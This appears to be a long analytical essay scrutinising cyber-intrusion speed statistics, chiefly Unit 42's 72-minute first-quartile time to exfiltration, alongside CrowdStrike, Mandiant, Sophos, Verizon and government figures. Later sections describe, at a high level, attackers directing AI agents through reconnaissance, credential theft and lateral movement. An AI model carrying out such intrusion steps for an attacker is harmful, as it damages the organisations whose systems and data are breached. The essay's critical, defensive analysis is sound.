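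The company's examples don't all use the same starting point. In Palo Alto Networks' *Frontier AI Threats* (2026), a talk published in June, a Unit 42 speaker described a theft by ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for its speed. The attackers used an AI-generated voice to deceive a help desk, obtained an account with access to the customer database Salesforce, and were downloading records within 40 seconds. Those 40 seconds seem to start when the attackers got the account, so they exclude the phone call and any steps between the two. Palo Alto Networks' *39 Seconds* (2026), a blog post published a month earlier, gave an almost identical figure for the time from initial access to exfiltration, without naming a case. Both figures may well come from the same intrusion.

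The end of the measurement is also ambiguous. "Confirmed" presumably means that investigators found proof of a theft and then dated the theft from the logs, since confirmation usually comes much later. But they could date it to the first file that left or to the last. In the 2026 edition, Unit 42 writes that intrusions "reached" exfiltration, which suggests the first file. An example in the 2025 edition suggests the last, because it describes the ransomware group RansomHub copying 500 gigabytes from a municipal government within seven hours of getting in. Copying that much in one hour would take a connection faster than one gigabit per second, so for large thefts, the choice between the first and last file could change the result by hours.

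An intrusion without a confirmed theft has no time to exfiltration, so the statistic covers only attackers who stole data. It can fall without any of them getting faster. If defenders catch more of the slow intruders before they take anything, those cases drop out of the data and the remaining thefts are quicker on average. Unit 42 has seen signs of earlier detection. About a quarter of its 2024 cases were "network intrusions", its label for cases where entry into the network is the only malicious activity it observes. It interpreted the rise in such cases as some clients calling for help sooner.

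Time to exfiltration also differs from dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before the victim discovers the intrusion. Median dwell time in Unit 42's cases fell from 26.5 days in 2021 to 13 days in 2023 and 7 days in 2024. This is an improvement, because victims are noticing intruders sooner. Seven days can still be too long, since the median time to theft is two days, although Unit 42 may have calculated the two medians from different sets of cases.

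### Quartiles, medians and averages

Suppose a firm investigated eleven thefts last year that took 20 minutes, 50 minutes, 5 hours, 9 hours, 1 day, 2 days, 3 days, 5 days, 9 days, 20 days and 60 days. The median is the middle (sixth) value, 2 days. The first quartile is the value that the fastest quarter of cases fall at or below. With eleven cases, that is the third value, 5 hours. The mean, which is what people usually mean by "average", is the total divided by eleven. It is about nine days, mostly because one theft took 60 days.

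Suppose that this year's thefts took exactly as long as before, except that the third-fastest took 72 minutes instead of 5 hours. The first quartile falls to 72 minutes, and the firm could truthfully say that its first-quartile time had become four times as fast, even though only one attacker was faster. The median is still 2 days, the mean is still about nine days, and two of the eleven thefts still took less than an hour.

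The 72-minute figure is the first quartile, which is the slowest time within the fastest quarter of timed intrusions. In the launch post for the 2026 edition, Palo Alto Networks wrote that attackers needed 72 minutes "in the fastest cases we investigated". But about seven in eight of the fastest quarter took less than an hour, since 22% of all the timed intrusions did.

The company has also mixed up medians and means. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* calls the 2021 median of nine days an "average" and the whole series the "mean time to exfiltrate". The abbreviation probably contributed to the mistake, because the 2026 edition shortens median time to exfiltration to MTTE, while the first M in the field's other common abbreviations, such as MTTD for mean time to detect, stands for "mean". A few very slow thefts can pull a mean far above the median, as in the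 invented list, so the true mean could be much longer than two days.

In the June talk, the speaker said that the average time had dropped from about nine or ten days "a couple of years ago" to 72 minutes. This compares the 2021 median with the 2025 first quartile, which makes the time appear to have fallen by a factor of about 180. Over the same period, the first quartile fell by a factor of about 12 and the median by a factor of 4.5. Palo Alto Networks' blog post about the 39-second theft describes the latest yearly change as a "400-times" increase in speed. An increase that large would have cut the previous year's 285 minutes to 43 seconds. Most likely somebody converted "4X" to 400% and then dropped the percent sign.

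### The figures since 2021

The series below comes from three annual editions.

| Year | First quartile | Median | Share under one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Just under 15 hours | 9 days | – |
| 2023 | – | 2 days | – |
| 2024 | 285 minutes | About 2 days | 19% |
| 2025 | 72 minutes | 2 days | 22% |

The median fell sharply between 2021 and 2023 and has stayed at two days since, so it doesn't show the large speedup in typical thefts in 2025 that the headline alone would suggest. But the median is rounded to the nearest day, so it could have fallen by as much as 40%, from two and a half days to one and a half, without any visible change. Unit 42 also gives the latest median "across the full dataset", which most naturally means all the timed cases in the 2026 edition, but could also include the older cases that the edition uses for comparison.

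There is some reason to think the median would have moved if thefts in general had sped up a lot. According to Palo Alto Networks, attackers in 2023 took data within a day of the compromise in almost 45% of cases and within two days in half, so only about 5% of cases fell between one day and two. If the distribution was similar in later years, another five or six thefts in every hundred finishing within a day would have brought the median down to a day or less.

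The mix of cases affects all these figures. In 2022 and 2023, the median time for thefts without extortion was under one day, well below the overall median for 2023. Unit 42 had expected extortion cases to be the fastest, and suggested that intruders may work more quickly when they only want data. Palo Alto Networks' summary of that edition, *Today's Attack Trends* (2024), concluded from the same figure that defenders must react to a ransom attack in less than 24 hours. This reverses the finding, which covers only cases without a ransom demand. A year with a larger share of these faster thefts would have a lower first quartile even if each type of case took as long as before.

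Unit 42 warned about this problem in the original version of *Incident Response Report 2024* (2024), where it reported an apparent decline in extortion with encryption but cautioned that the decline might not be real. Its clients had become larger and better defended, and they were calling earlier in the attack, so "there may be a dataset bias at work". Both changes could also affect time to exfiltration, but the 2026 edition has no such warning beside the 72-minute figure, only a general note about the clientele in its methodology.

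The choice of statistic also affects the comparison with AI. For the 2025 edition, Unit 42 simulated a ransomware attack that used generative AI at every stage and reached exfiltration in 25 minutes. It compared this with the median of two days and called it about 100 times faster. When Unit 42 linked the simulation to real cases a year later, it cited the first quartile instead, although the median was still two days.

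### Why the quartile fell so far

The first quartile of theft times fell to a quarter of its previous value in 2025, while the share of thefts that took less than an hour rose by only three percentage points. Both figures can be right because few thefts in 2024 took between 60 and 285 minutes. That year, 19% took less than 60 minutes and 25% took 285 minutes or less, which leaves 6% spread over nearly four hours.

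If thefts are ranked from fastest to slowest, the first quartile is the time taken by the theft a quarter of the way down the list. In 2024, thefts were sparse just below the first quartile, where each percentage point of cases spanned an average of 37 minutes. When a few more fast thefts are added, the quartile therefore drops steeply into this range.

According to the published figures, the share of thefts completed within 72 minutes rose by at most six percentage points from 2024 to 2025. In 2024 the share was at least 19%, because that many took less than an hour, and at most 25%, because that many took 285 minutes or less. In 2025 it was 25%. If Unit 42 had timed 200 thefts in each year, the fourfold change from 285 minutes to 72 would correspond to at most 12 more thefts completed within 72 minutes.

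With 200 timed thefts in each year, the counts would look like this:

| Time to exfiltration | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 minutes | 38 | 44 |
| From 60 minutes up to the first quartile | 12, over 225 minutes | 6, over 12 minutes |
| Longer than the first quartile | 150 | 150 |

The six extra thefts in the top row don't necessarily explain the entire drop. If the 12 thefts in the 2024 gap were evenly spaced, six more fast cases would have lowered the first quartile from 285 minutes to about 170. For it to fall to 72, some cases must have clustered just past one hour. Half of the 2024 gap cases may already have been there, or a few more may have arrived in 2025.

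A single campaign could produce such a bunch, because the attackers repeat the same steps and are likely to take similar times across victims. In 2025, for example, attackers used stolen access tokens from Drift, a sales chat tool that companies connect to Salesforce, to reach the Salesforce data of many organisations. Unit 42 investigated at least one of these intrusions. It is impossible to tell from the published data whether any campaign shifted the first quartile, but in a sample of 200, about half a dozen clients would be enough to do so.

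### How much of the change could be chance

Even if attackers had worked at the same speed in both years, the figures would have differed somewhat because different victims called Unit 42. The usual way to estimate this variation is to treat the timed cases as a random sample from a much larger number of thefts. The cases aren't a random sample, so the results below are a rough guide and probably understate the variation.

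The calculation requires the number of timed cases, which Unit 42 hasn't published. The two editions draw on more than 500 and more than 750 cases, but only cases with a confirmed theft can be timed. Even among extortion cases, where stolen data gives attackers leverage, only 57% involved data theft in 2025. A few hundred timed cases a year seems plausible, and 200 is a reasonable assumption for 2024.

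In a random sample of n cases, the share that falls below the true first quartile is 25% on average, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / n). For 200 cases, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, in each direction, so the interval for the first quartile runs from about the 19th percentile of the sample to about the 31st.

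For 2024, the lower end of that interval is about 60 minutes, because 19% of cases took less than an hour. The upper end, the time at the 31st percentile, is unpublished but must lie between 285 minutes and two days. So with 200 timed cases, the 2024 data would be compatible with a true first quartile of 72 minutes. The 2025 figure is also uncertain, and its interval would extend above 72 minutes by an unknown amount.

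Comparing the two years directly is more informative. The standard test divides the difference between two shares by its standard error. If nothing has really changed, the result, called z, is above 1.96 or below -1.96 only 5% of the time. The table shows the test for the share of thefts under 60 minutes and the share within 72 minutes. The 2024 share within 72 minutes, 19.5%, is an estimate that assumes the cases in the gap were spread roughly evenly.

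| Timed cases in 2024 and 2025 (assumed) | z for under 60 minutes (19% and 22%) | z for within 72 minutes (about 19.5% and 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 300 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 500 and 750 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The rise in the share of thefts that took under an hour could easily be chance. Even if all 500 cases from one year and all 750 from the other had a recorded time, a difference of three percentage points or more would appear in about one in five such comparisons when nothing had really changed.

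The share within 72 minutes is a somewhat stronger sign of change. The difference would pass the conventional threshold for statistical significance if all 1,250 cases had been timed, but that is hardly possible, given how many intrusions end without a confirmed theft. The test also makes the result look stronger than it is, because the 72-minute cut-off comes from the 2025 data. Picking the point where a year's figures stand out and then testing it on those same figures produces "significant" differences too often.

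The assumption that cases are independent makes both columns look better than they should. An analyst learns less about attackers in general from twenty victims of one campaign than from twenty victims of twenty different groups, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of cases. Because the published 19% and 22% are rounded, the actual difference could also be anywhere between two and four points.

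Attackers may still have sped up. With 500 and 750 timed cases, the 95% interval for the change in the share of cases under an hour would run from a fall of about 1.5 percentage points to a rise of about 7.5. The data can't exclude a rise of 7 points, which would be a large change in a single year.

There could also be a bigger difference at durations that Unit 42 doesn't report. In 2024, a quarter of thefts took 285 minutes or less. In 2025, the share within 285 minutes must have been at least 25%, since that many took no more than 72 minutes, and it can't have been much above 50%, since the median was two days. Both 26% and 40% would fit every figure Unit 42 has published. If the share was 40%, far more thefts finished within five hours than the year before, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation even with only 200 and 300 timed cases (z would be about 3.5). If it was 26%, little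 changed except in a few cases near the one-hour mark.

In the longer series, the first quartile fell from just under 15 hours in 2021 to under 5 hours in 2024, and then to 72 minutes in 2025. Chance is a less convincing explanation for this twelvefold fall over four years than for one step of it, though the mix of clients also had longer to change. The fastest thefts have probably become faster since 2021, but the 2025 figure alone can't establish by how much.

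### What remains unpublished

It is also unclear which months the 2025 figure covers. Unit 42 compares "calendar year 2024" with "calendar year 2025", but the cases in the 2026 edition end on 30 September 2025. The 2025 figure may therefore cover only nine months, which would include about 560 of the 750 cases if they arrived at an even rate, and fewer with a confirmed theft. Unit 42 may instead have used "calendar year" loosely for the twelve months from October 2024, in which case some intrusions from late 2024 could count towards both years and hide part of a real difference. Or it may have added later cases for this one measurement. The previous edition has a similar problem, because its main sample covers fifteen months but it describes the results as those of 2024.

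The figure also depends on how Unit 42 assigns an intrusion to a year. Sorting by the date the client called would introduce little bias, but sorting by the date of the break-in would leave out 2025 intrusions that nobody had discovered by the end of September. In those cases the intruder would tend to have stayed hidden for a long time and may have taken longer to steal anything, so leaving them out would make the 2025 thefts look faster than they were.

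Unit 42 could answer most of these questions by publishing the full distribution of times for both years, which it could do without identifying any client. Publishing only the number of thefts it timed in each year and the share of the 2025 thefts that took 285 minutes or less would still help a great deal.

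## How other investigators' figures compare

Several other firms publish yearly figures on how fast intruders work. Their newest reports put various steps of an intrusion at 22 seconds, 29 minutes, 3.4 hours, three days and 14 days. These figures don't contradict one another or Unit 42's 72 minutes, because each times something different.

### Four clocks in one intrusion

Investigators mostly measure four intervals, all starting at initial access. Hand-off time ends when a second criminal group takes over from the one that broke in, and breakout time ends when the intruder first moves to another system. The other two are time to exfiltration and dwell time. The table shows all four for an invented intrusion.

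| Moment | Event | Clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday evening | A criminal looks for a way in | None has started |
| Monday, 09:00 | The criminal's malware runs on an employee's laptop | All four start |
| Monday, 09:10 | A ransomware group takes over the connection | Hand-off time: 10 minutes |
| Monday, 09:40 | The group logs in to a file server | Breakout time: 40 minutes |
| Monday, 13:00 | The group copies the first files out | Time to exfiltration: 4 hours |
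| Thursday, 09:00 | The victim notices | Dwell time: 3 days |

None of the four includes the search on Sunday evening. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) reports an account by an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike of an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker told an AI agent to find a way in, and 90 minutes later it had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider send commands to a database. Those 90 minutes ended at about the point where Unit 42 would have started timing, so they are not directly comparable to its 72 minutes.

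The events don't always happen in the order of the table. An intruder who logs in to a SaaS application with a stolen token can copy the data without touching a second machine, so the theft has a time to exfiltration but no breakout time. A ransomware attack can itself end the dwell time, because the victim learns of the intrusion from the ransom note. Dwell time therefore falls when ransomware groups work faster, and the statistics don't distinguish this from security teams noticing intruders sooner.

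The firms also summarise their cases differently. CrowdStrike publishes an average breakout time, Mandiant (Google's incident response business) and the security company Sophos publish medians, and Unit 42's 72 minutes is a first quartile. CrowdStrike's 29-minute average can include intrusions in which nobody stole anything, while Unit 42's figure comes from the fast end of confirmed thefts, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how long intruders take between their first move and the theft. Comparing each firm's figure with the same firm's earlier figure avoids most of this trouble, as long as the firm hasn't changed its method.

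### What changed in 2025

The four reports below draw on different material. CrowdStrike (2026) based its Global Threat Report on what its analysts and threat hunters saw in 2025, when they were tracking more than 281 named adversaries. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant investigations in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Sophos (2026) used cases from its incident response teams and from its managed detection service, which monitors customers' systems. Tech Economy puts that sample at over 600 incidents. Verizon, the US telecoms company, has by far the largest collection, with 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, of which 22,000 were confirmed data breaches, according to Verdict.

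| Report | Measure | Earlier figure | Newest figure | Faster attacks? | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Average breakout time, criminal groups | About 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes | Yes | AI |
| Mandiant | Median hand-off time | Over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds | Yes | Closer cooperation between criminal groups |
| Mandiant | Median dwell time | 11 days | 14 days | Not measured directly | More long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers |
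| Sophos | Median time to Active Directory | 11 hours | 3.4 hours | Yes | No specific cause |
| Sophos | Median dwell time | 2 days | 3 days | Unclear | Attackers' movements and quicker defenders |
| Verizon | Breaches that began with a software flaw | 20% | 31% | Yes, in exploiting flaws | AI, in general terms |

CrowdStrike describes the change from 48 minutes to 29 as a 65% increase in speed (29 multiplied by 1.65 is about 48), which means the time fell by about 40%. It doesn't print the 2024 average of 48 minutes beside the new figure, so a reader could mistake the 65% for a cut in time and put the 2024 average at 83 minutes.

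Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on a company network, and an intruder who controls it can usually reach almost everything else. SecurityBrief UK gave the 11-hour median in its account of the previous edition of Sophos's report. The median then fell to 3.4 hours, and because a median is the middle value, a few very fast cases can't have produced such a large drop.

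The hand-off time fell furthest, by a factor of more than 1,300 in three years. Previously, one criminal group broke in and then sold the access to another on an underground market. Google Cloud says the first group now often installs the second group's preferred malware or connection during the original infection. The 22 seconds is therefore mostly the time one program takes to fetch another. A ransomware operator could be at the keyboard 22 seconds after an employee clicks on a malicious advertisement, but the figure doesn't show that.

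Mandiant's median dwell time, by contrast, rose. Mandiant attributes the rise mainly to spies who hide in network equipment that security software doesn't cover, and to North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* gives a dwell time of 122 days for espionage cases. So fast criminals may have become faster even while the median rose, because Mandiant investigated more of these slow intrusions.

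Sophos's median dwell time is harder to interpret because Sophos writes that it "declined to three days" but reported two days in the previous edition. That edition was the first to include customers of the managed detection service, and SecurityBrief UK says their inclusion caused the drop from four days to two. Sophos may be comparing the new figure with an older one or with a different group of customers. Until the baseline is clear, the three-day figure is poor evidence of a change in either direction.

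Verizon's speed claim concerns an earlier stage of an attack than any of the others. According to ThaiCERT's summary, *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), attackers now compromise systems within hours, where they used to need months. This covers only the time up to initial access. A criminal who exploits a new flaw within a day of its publication might then take a week to steal anything.

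These reports make it more likely that intrusions really sped up in 2025. The fall in Unit 42's first quartile from 285 to 72 minutes could, on its own, be partly chance, but CrowdStrike and Sophos also recorded faster progress that year, with different clients and definitions. Their results are also compatible with Unit 42's unchanged median, which is rounded to whole days. But none of the figures in the table measures how long the theft itself took. CrowdStrike's average breakout time fell by 19 minutes, while Unit 42's first quartile fell by 213, so the other firms' figures are much better evidence that intrusions sped up than of how much they did.

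### Which firms credit AI

CrowdStrike (2026) makes the strongest claim, writing in its press release that breakout time fell "as AI accelerated attacks". It was more careful in its blog post of the same day, which gives the breakout figure in one paragraph and describes attackers' use of AI in the next. Palo Alto Networks' publicity differed from Unit 42's report in much the same way. CrowdStrike does have examples, such as a criminal group it calls PUNK SPIDER that used AI-generated scripts to collect passwords faster and erase evidence, but a few examples can't show what lowered an average. CrowdStrike doesn't connect AI with the fastest theft the release mentions, in which data began to leave within four minutes of initial access.

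Sophos is the most sceptical. Beneath the 2026 report's title on its *Active Adversary* page, it writes that AI hype "didn't deliver a sea change for practical defense". That claim is about defence, and would still hold if attackers used AI every day for the same old techniques. Sophos traced 67% of its incidents to identity weaknesses, and CrowdStrike found no malware in 82% of its detections. Both figures match Unit 42's description of intruders who log in with someone else's account, but they don't fit well with a headline about malware.

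In *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon writes in broad terms that AI is "fundamentally reshaping the cybersecurity industry", but notes that its 2025 data predate the latest models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that the share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20% to 31%, and treats the rise as support for the same trend. The rise could support it, since AI helps people find and exploit flaws, but the 31% includes every breach that began that way, with or without AI.

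Some of the coverage missed that distinction. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* says in its headline that AI helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31% of recent breaches, and ThaiCERT's headline is similar. Verizon encouraged this error by writing that nearly a third of breaches start with exploitation "in an AI world". Its release also says that AI bot traffic is growing by 21% a month. Readers could mistake this for a measure of attacks, but Hackread explains that the traffic comes from internet crawlers, which are programs that visit and copy web pages.

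Verizon supplements its breach data on AI with some results from a year of investigations at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, into attackers' use of AI (Guru, Moix and Klein, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026). Such investigations can show what attackers ask a model to do, but not what share of all breaches involved a model, because Anthropic selected the cases for their use of AI.

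### Government warnings in late 2026

Government agencies have no product to sell, and their recent assessments are more definite about AI than most of the firms' reports on 2025. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on 24 November 2026, three of the centre's officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks hit several sectors, with effects ranging from outages to compromised systems. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out the steps of an attack. Developers had built these frameworks for red teaming, in which an organisation hires people to attack it and find its weaknesses.

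Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency thinks the frameworks help because they work faster than a person without such tools, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. But the officials found that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attacks also leave many traces in a victim's logs, though later frameworks might leave fewer.

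This fits the longer-term view of the NCSC, which judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, that AI was highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals. Neither document supports the idea that AI has made malware more complex. However, other analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly build custom malware for each target. That would be a sign that malware has become cheaper to develop, and it makes attackers harder to identify by their tools.

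According to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*, a public FBI warning on 5 December described attackers using AI for several stages of an intrusion with little human involvement, and stealing data at speeds that people would find hard to match. Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı* covers an FBI advisory on Artex, the framework that the NCSC considers the most prominent, and reports that the tool can reduce the time from initial targeting to privileged access to under three hours. This covers a different interval from the other figures, because it starts before the attacker gets in and stops before any data leave. It also reflects what the tool can do, and the typical time may be much longer.

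Artex was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The security firm Infrawatch counted 8,105 computers running Artex or similar frameworks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of them may belong to legitimate testers, so the count is an upper limit on the number run by attackers.

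These warnings are good evidence that AI was speeding up attacks by autumn 2026, but much weaker evidence about Unit 42's figure. Unit 42's sample ended on 30 September 2025, and the rise that the NCSC describes began about a year later. By then, attackers had better models and ready-made frameworks to run them in.

### Cases that never reach a dataset

Like Unit 42's sample, the other firms' cases leave out attacks that nobody noticed or that victims handled without outside help. The NCSC's caseload gives an idea of how many attacks this excludes, although victims don't pay for the agency's help. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026. It had to support the victim in 337 of them, and 80 were nationally significant. An analyst who saw only those 80 would be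 studying fewer than one in twenty reported attacks, and would probably get a poor idea of how the others went.

Data from firms that sell detection software passes through a further filter. ASIS International reports that CrowdStrike's threat hunters start from more than 14 million possible signs of an attack each day and send customers about 36,000 alerts a year. The intrusions they find depend on what the software records and which signs they follow up. An intrusion stopped on the first machine has no breakout time, so better detection could lower the average breakout time by removing slow intruders from the data, just as it could lower Unit 42's time to exfiltration.

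These effects can be strong. In Sophos's previous edition, adding customers with round-the-clock monitoring to the incident response cases halved the median dwell time, from four days to two, which is not evidence of whether attackers had changed. That drop is proportionally as large as many of the yearly changes that firms present as trends.

CrowdStrike has since changed what it counts as well. Earlier editions of its separate Threat Hunting Report included only intrusions in which a person was typing commands. The August 2026 edition, which covers the twelve months to June, also includes automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) reports that intrusions rose about 4%, compared with 27% in the previous edition. The two percentages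 describe different sets of attacks, so they don't show that growth has slowed. The change was still sensible, since the old definition could have missed an attack that an AI agent ran by itself.

Even when a case reaches investigators, they may be unable to time it, because they need logs to date the break-in and Sophos complains of missing logs. Systems usually delete old logs first, so the record of the break-in is more likely to be missing for a long intrusion than for a short one. The cases investigators can time would then be faster, on average, than all cases.

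The firms share most of these filters, and a large campaign can hit clients of several firms at once. Reports of faster attacks from two firms are therefore better evidence than a report from one, but weaker than two independent samples would be. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, citing Reuters, describes response firms overwhelmed by requests in late 2026. If they take the most urgent cases first, the 2026 figures in their next editions will contain more fast and destructive attacks even if such attacks have not become more common.

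Sophos found that 79% of data exfiltration took place outside business hours. Intruders who paid no attention to the clock would produce nearly the same figure, because 76% of all hours fall outside a 40-hour working week. The corresponding figure for launching ransomware, 88%, is a clearer sign of deliberate timing.

### Commercial interest and a withdrawn paper

CrowdStrike, Google and Sophos sell faster detection or response, so they have much the same commercial interest as Palo Alto Networks. But these firms hold most of the case data, so dismissing all their figures for that reason would leave little to study. The shared interest also doesn't always lead to the same message. Sophos plays down AI, and Mandiant published a rise in dwell time, an awkward result for an industry that sells detection. Sophos's finding that defenders reacted faster, particularly where it monitored the customer's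 systems, deserves more caution because it favours a service Sophos sells, and customers who pay for monitoring probably differ from the rest in other ways.

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly a figure can go wrong when nobody checks the cases behind it. The paper analysed more than 2,800 incidents and presented 80% of ransomware attacks as "AI-driven". Its exact claim, as quoted in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, was that 80.83% of ransomware events in 2024 "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". Two of its four authors were at MIT's business school, Sloan, and two worked for the cybersecurity company Safe Security.

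That sentence describes the attackers, so if a group had used a chatbot once to translate a ransom note, every attack it carried out that year could count towards the 80.83%. The paper's subtitle nevertheless called the attacks AI-driven, and an MIT Sloan blog post in September said that 80% of ransomware attacks "now use artificial intelligence". The same month, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks and called the data comprehensive.

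Security researchers objected in October. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many ransomware groups, wrote that the paper labelled almost every major group as an AI user without evidence, including Emotet, a malware operation that he said had not existed for years. Gooding (2025) found in *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware* that the paper cited advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, though none of them mentioned AI. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* recounts that Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked the paper's title and methods. MIT Sloan then took the paper off its website and announced a revised version, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

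Beaumont's criticism of the evidence was sound, but he also claimed more than his own evidence supported. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him arguing that incident responders still see the classic ways in, such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices, and that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". But FunkSec had already appeared by then. An intruder who gets in through an unpatched device may also have used a model to write the exploit, and a table of entry routes would not show that.

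CrowdStrike's most quoted figure on AI is an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" from 2024 to 2025. This figure, too, counts attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not they used it in those attacks. It could rise because those groups attacked more often or because more groups started using AI and got the label. CrowdStrike has a better basis for its labels than the withdrawn paper had, since it names groups and describes what they did with AI. But the figure still can't show how many attacks involved AI or whether AI made any of them faster.

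## Which steps of a data theft AI shortens

Unit 42's time to exfiltration covers only the middle of a data theft, so AI could shorten attackers' preparation by weeks without lowering that figure. The table lists the steps in their usual order, though intruders often repeat or skip some.

| Step | What takes the time | On the clock? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Finding a target with a weakness | No |
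| Initial access | Getting someone to fall for a message, or getting an attack on a flaw to work | No, the clock starts when this succeeds |
| Finding out what is there | Mapping machines, accounts and cloud services | Yes |
| Gaining privileges | Finding a password, token or flaw that opens more systems | Yes, if the theft requires it |
| Locating valuable data | Going through folders and databases | Yes |
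| Copying data out | The amount of data and the speed of the connection | Up to the first file or the last, depending on the definition |
| Extortion | Waiting for the victim to answer | No |

The table has no row for writing malware because attackers normally do it in advance. It lengthens an intrusion only when the attacker has to write or repair code partway through, for example because a script fails on an unfamiliar server.

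### Before the clock starts

Attackers had automated much of their reconnaissance before AI agents could help. The 2025 edition of Unit 42's report describes a campaign that scanned more than 230 million targets for sensitive information. According to the 2026 edition, scans for a newly announced software flaw begin within 15 minutes of the announcement. Neither kind of scan requires a language model. A model is more useful for the next step, choosing which systems on a very long list are worth attacking.

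Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes an agent that received instructions from its operator over Telegram, then searched for targets, downloaded published attack code and tried it out. Unit 42 could follow the work closely because the agent had accidentally exposed its own files to the internet.

The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes one session from May 2026. The agent began with a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 exposed systems. Only one looked vulnerable, and its settings blocked the attack. The agent then compared ten families of products and chose n8n, which companies use to automate routine work. A search engine for internet-connected systems listed 25,209 copies of n8n in China. The agent sampled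 about 100, probed roughly 40 and found three running a vulnerable version, but it couldn't get into any of them. More than 50 further attempts also failed.

Unit 42's researchers credited the agent with "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". That seems generous, since the search engine produced the long list and the agent examined only a small part of it. But a person would have needed much longer than a few minutes to choose a product, check versions and drop a dead end. The operator's confirmed successes all came from manual attacks. Unit 42 confirmed three, though The Hacker News points out that Unit 42's report also mentions commands run on 11 other systems and doesn't reconcile the two numbers. In this session, AI made reconnaissance much faster but produced no initial access.

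Initial access often involves waiting for an employee to open a message or for a guessed password to work. AI helps attackers write more convincing messages, imitate a colleague's voice on the phone and approach hundreds of organisations at once. This can lead to more break-ins, but the length of each one is measured only from the moment an attempt succeeds.

AI could shorten the measured time indirectly, by helping more intruders get in through routes that leave them less work to do. Muddled Libra, a criminal group, has used AI-generated audio and video to impersonate employees in calls to help desks. Such a call may give the group an account that already has access to the right database, while an intruder who starts with malware on a junior employee's laptop has more work left. Unit 42 hasn't published times by entry route that would show this effect.

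Most published attack times leave out the hours spent writing tools, but a case that Google's Mandiant investigated in the second quarter of 2026 includes some of that preparation. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that an attacker who had broken into one organisation's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign to steal credentials from others. The campaign took less than six hours and collected thousands of credentials. This is a rare case where the total time reflects AI's help with code. For the organisations whose credentials were stolen, though, much of that time passed before the attacker touched their systems.

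### Inside the victim's systems

The best evidence on the steps within the period that Unit 42 measures comes from the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman described on 24 November 2026. More than ten campaigns took place between July and September, against government bodies and companies in sectors such as logistics, hospitality and manufacturing. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* that each began with a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands on a web server. A person provided this access and set the goals, such as going after the payment system. An AI agent then surveyed the systems, collected credentials, gained privileges and moved to other machines. The agent therefore started work at about the moment when Unit 42 would start timing.

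The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds when the agent was, a 17-fold difference. This is a direct comparison of people and agents in live intrusions, so it is more useful than most figures on AI and speed. The attacks didn't necessarily progress 17 times as fast, because an agent may run ten commands where an experienced intruder would run two, and some of its commands will achieve nothing.

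One attack involved about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, an average of one every 10.5 seconds. The median gap was only 1.4 seconds, so a few long pauses must have taken up most of the time. Some commands are slow to run, and the agent may also have been waiting for a response from the model or an instruction from its operator.

Those 140 minutes were spread over two days, and time to exfiltration includes the idle hours. Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands. At the same average pace, those commands would take about 23 of the campaign's 288 hours, so an agent that worked instantly would have finished only about a day sooner.

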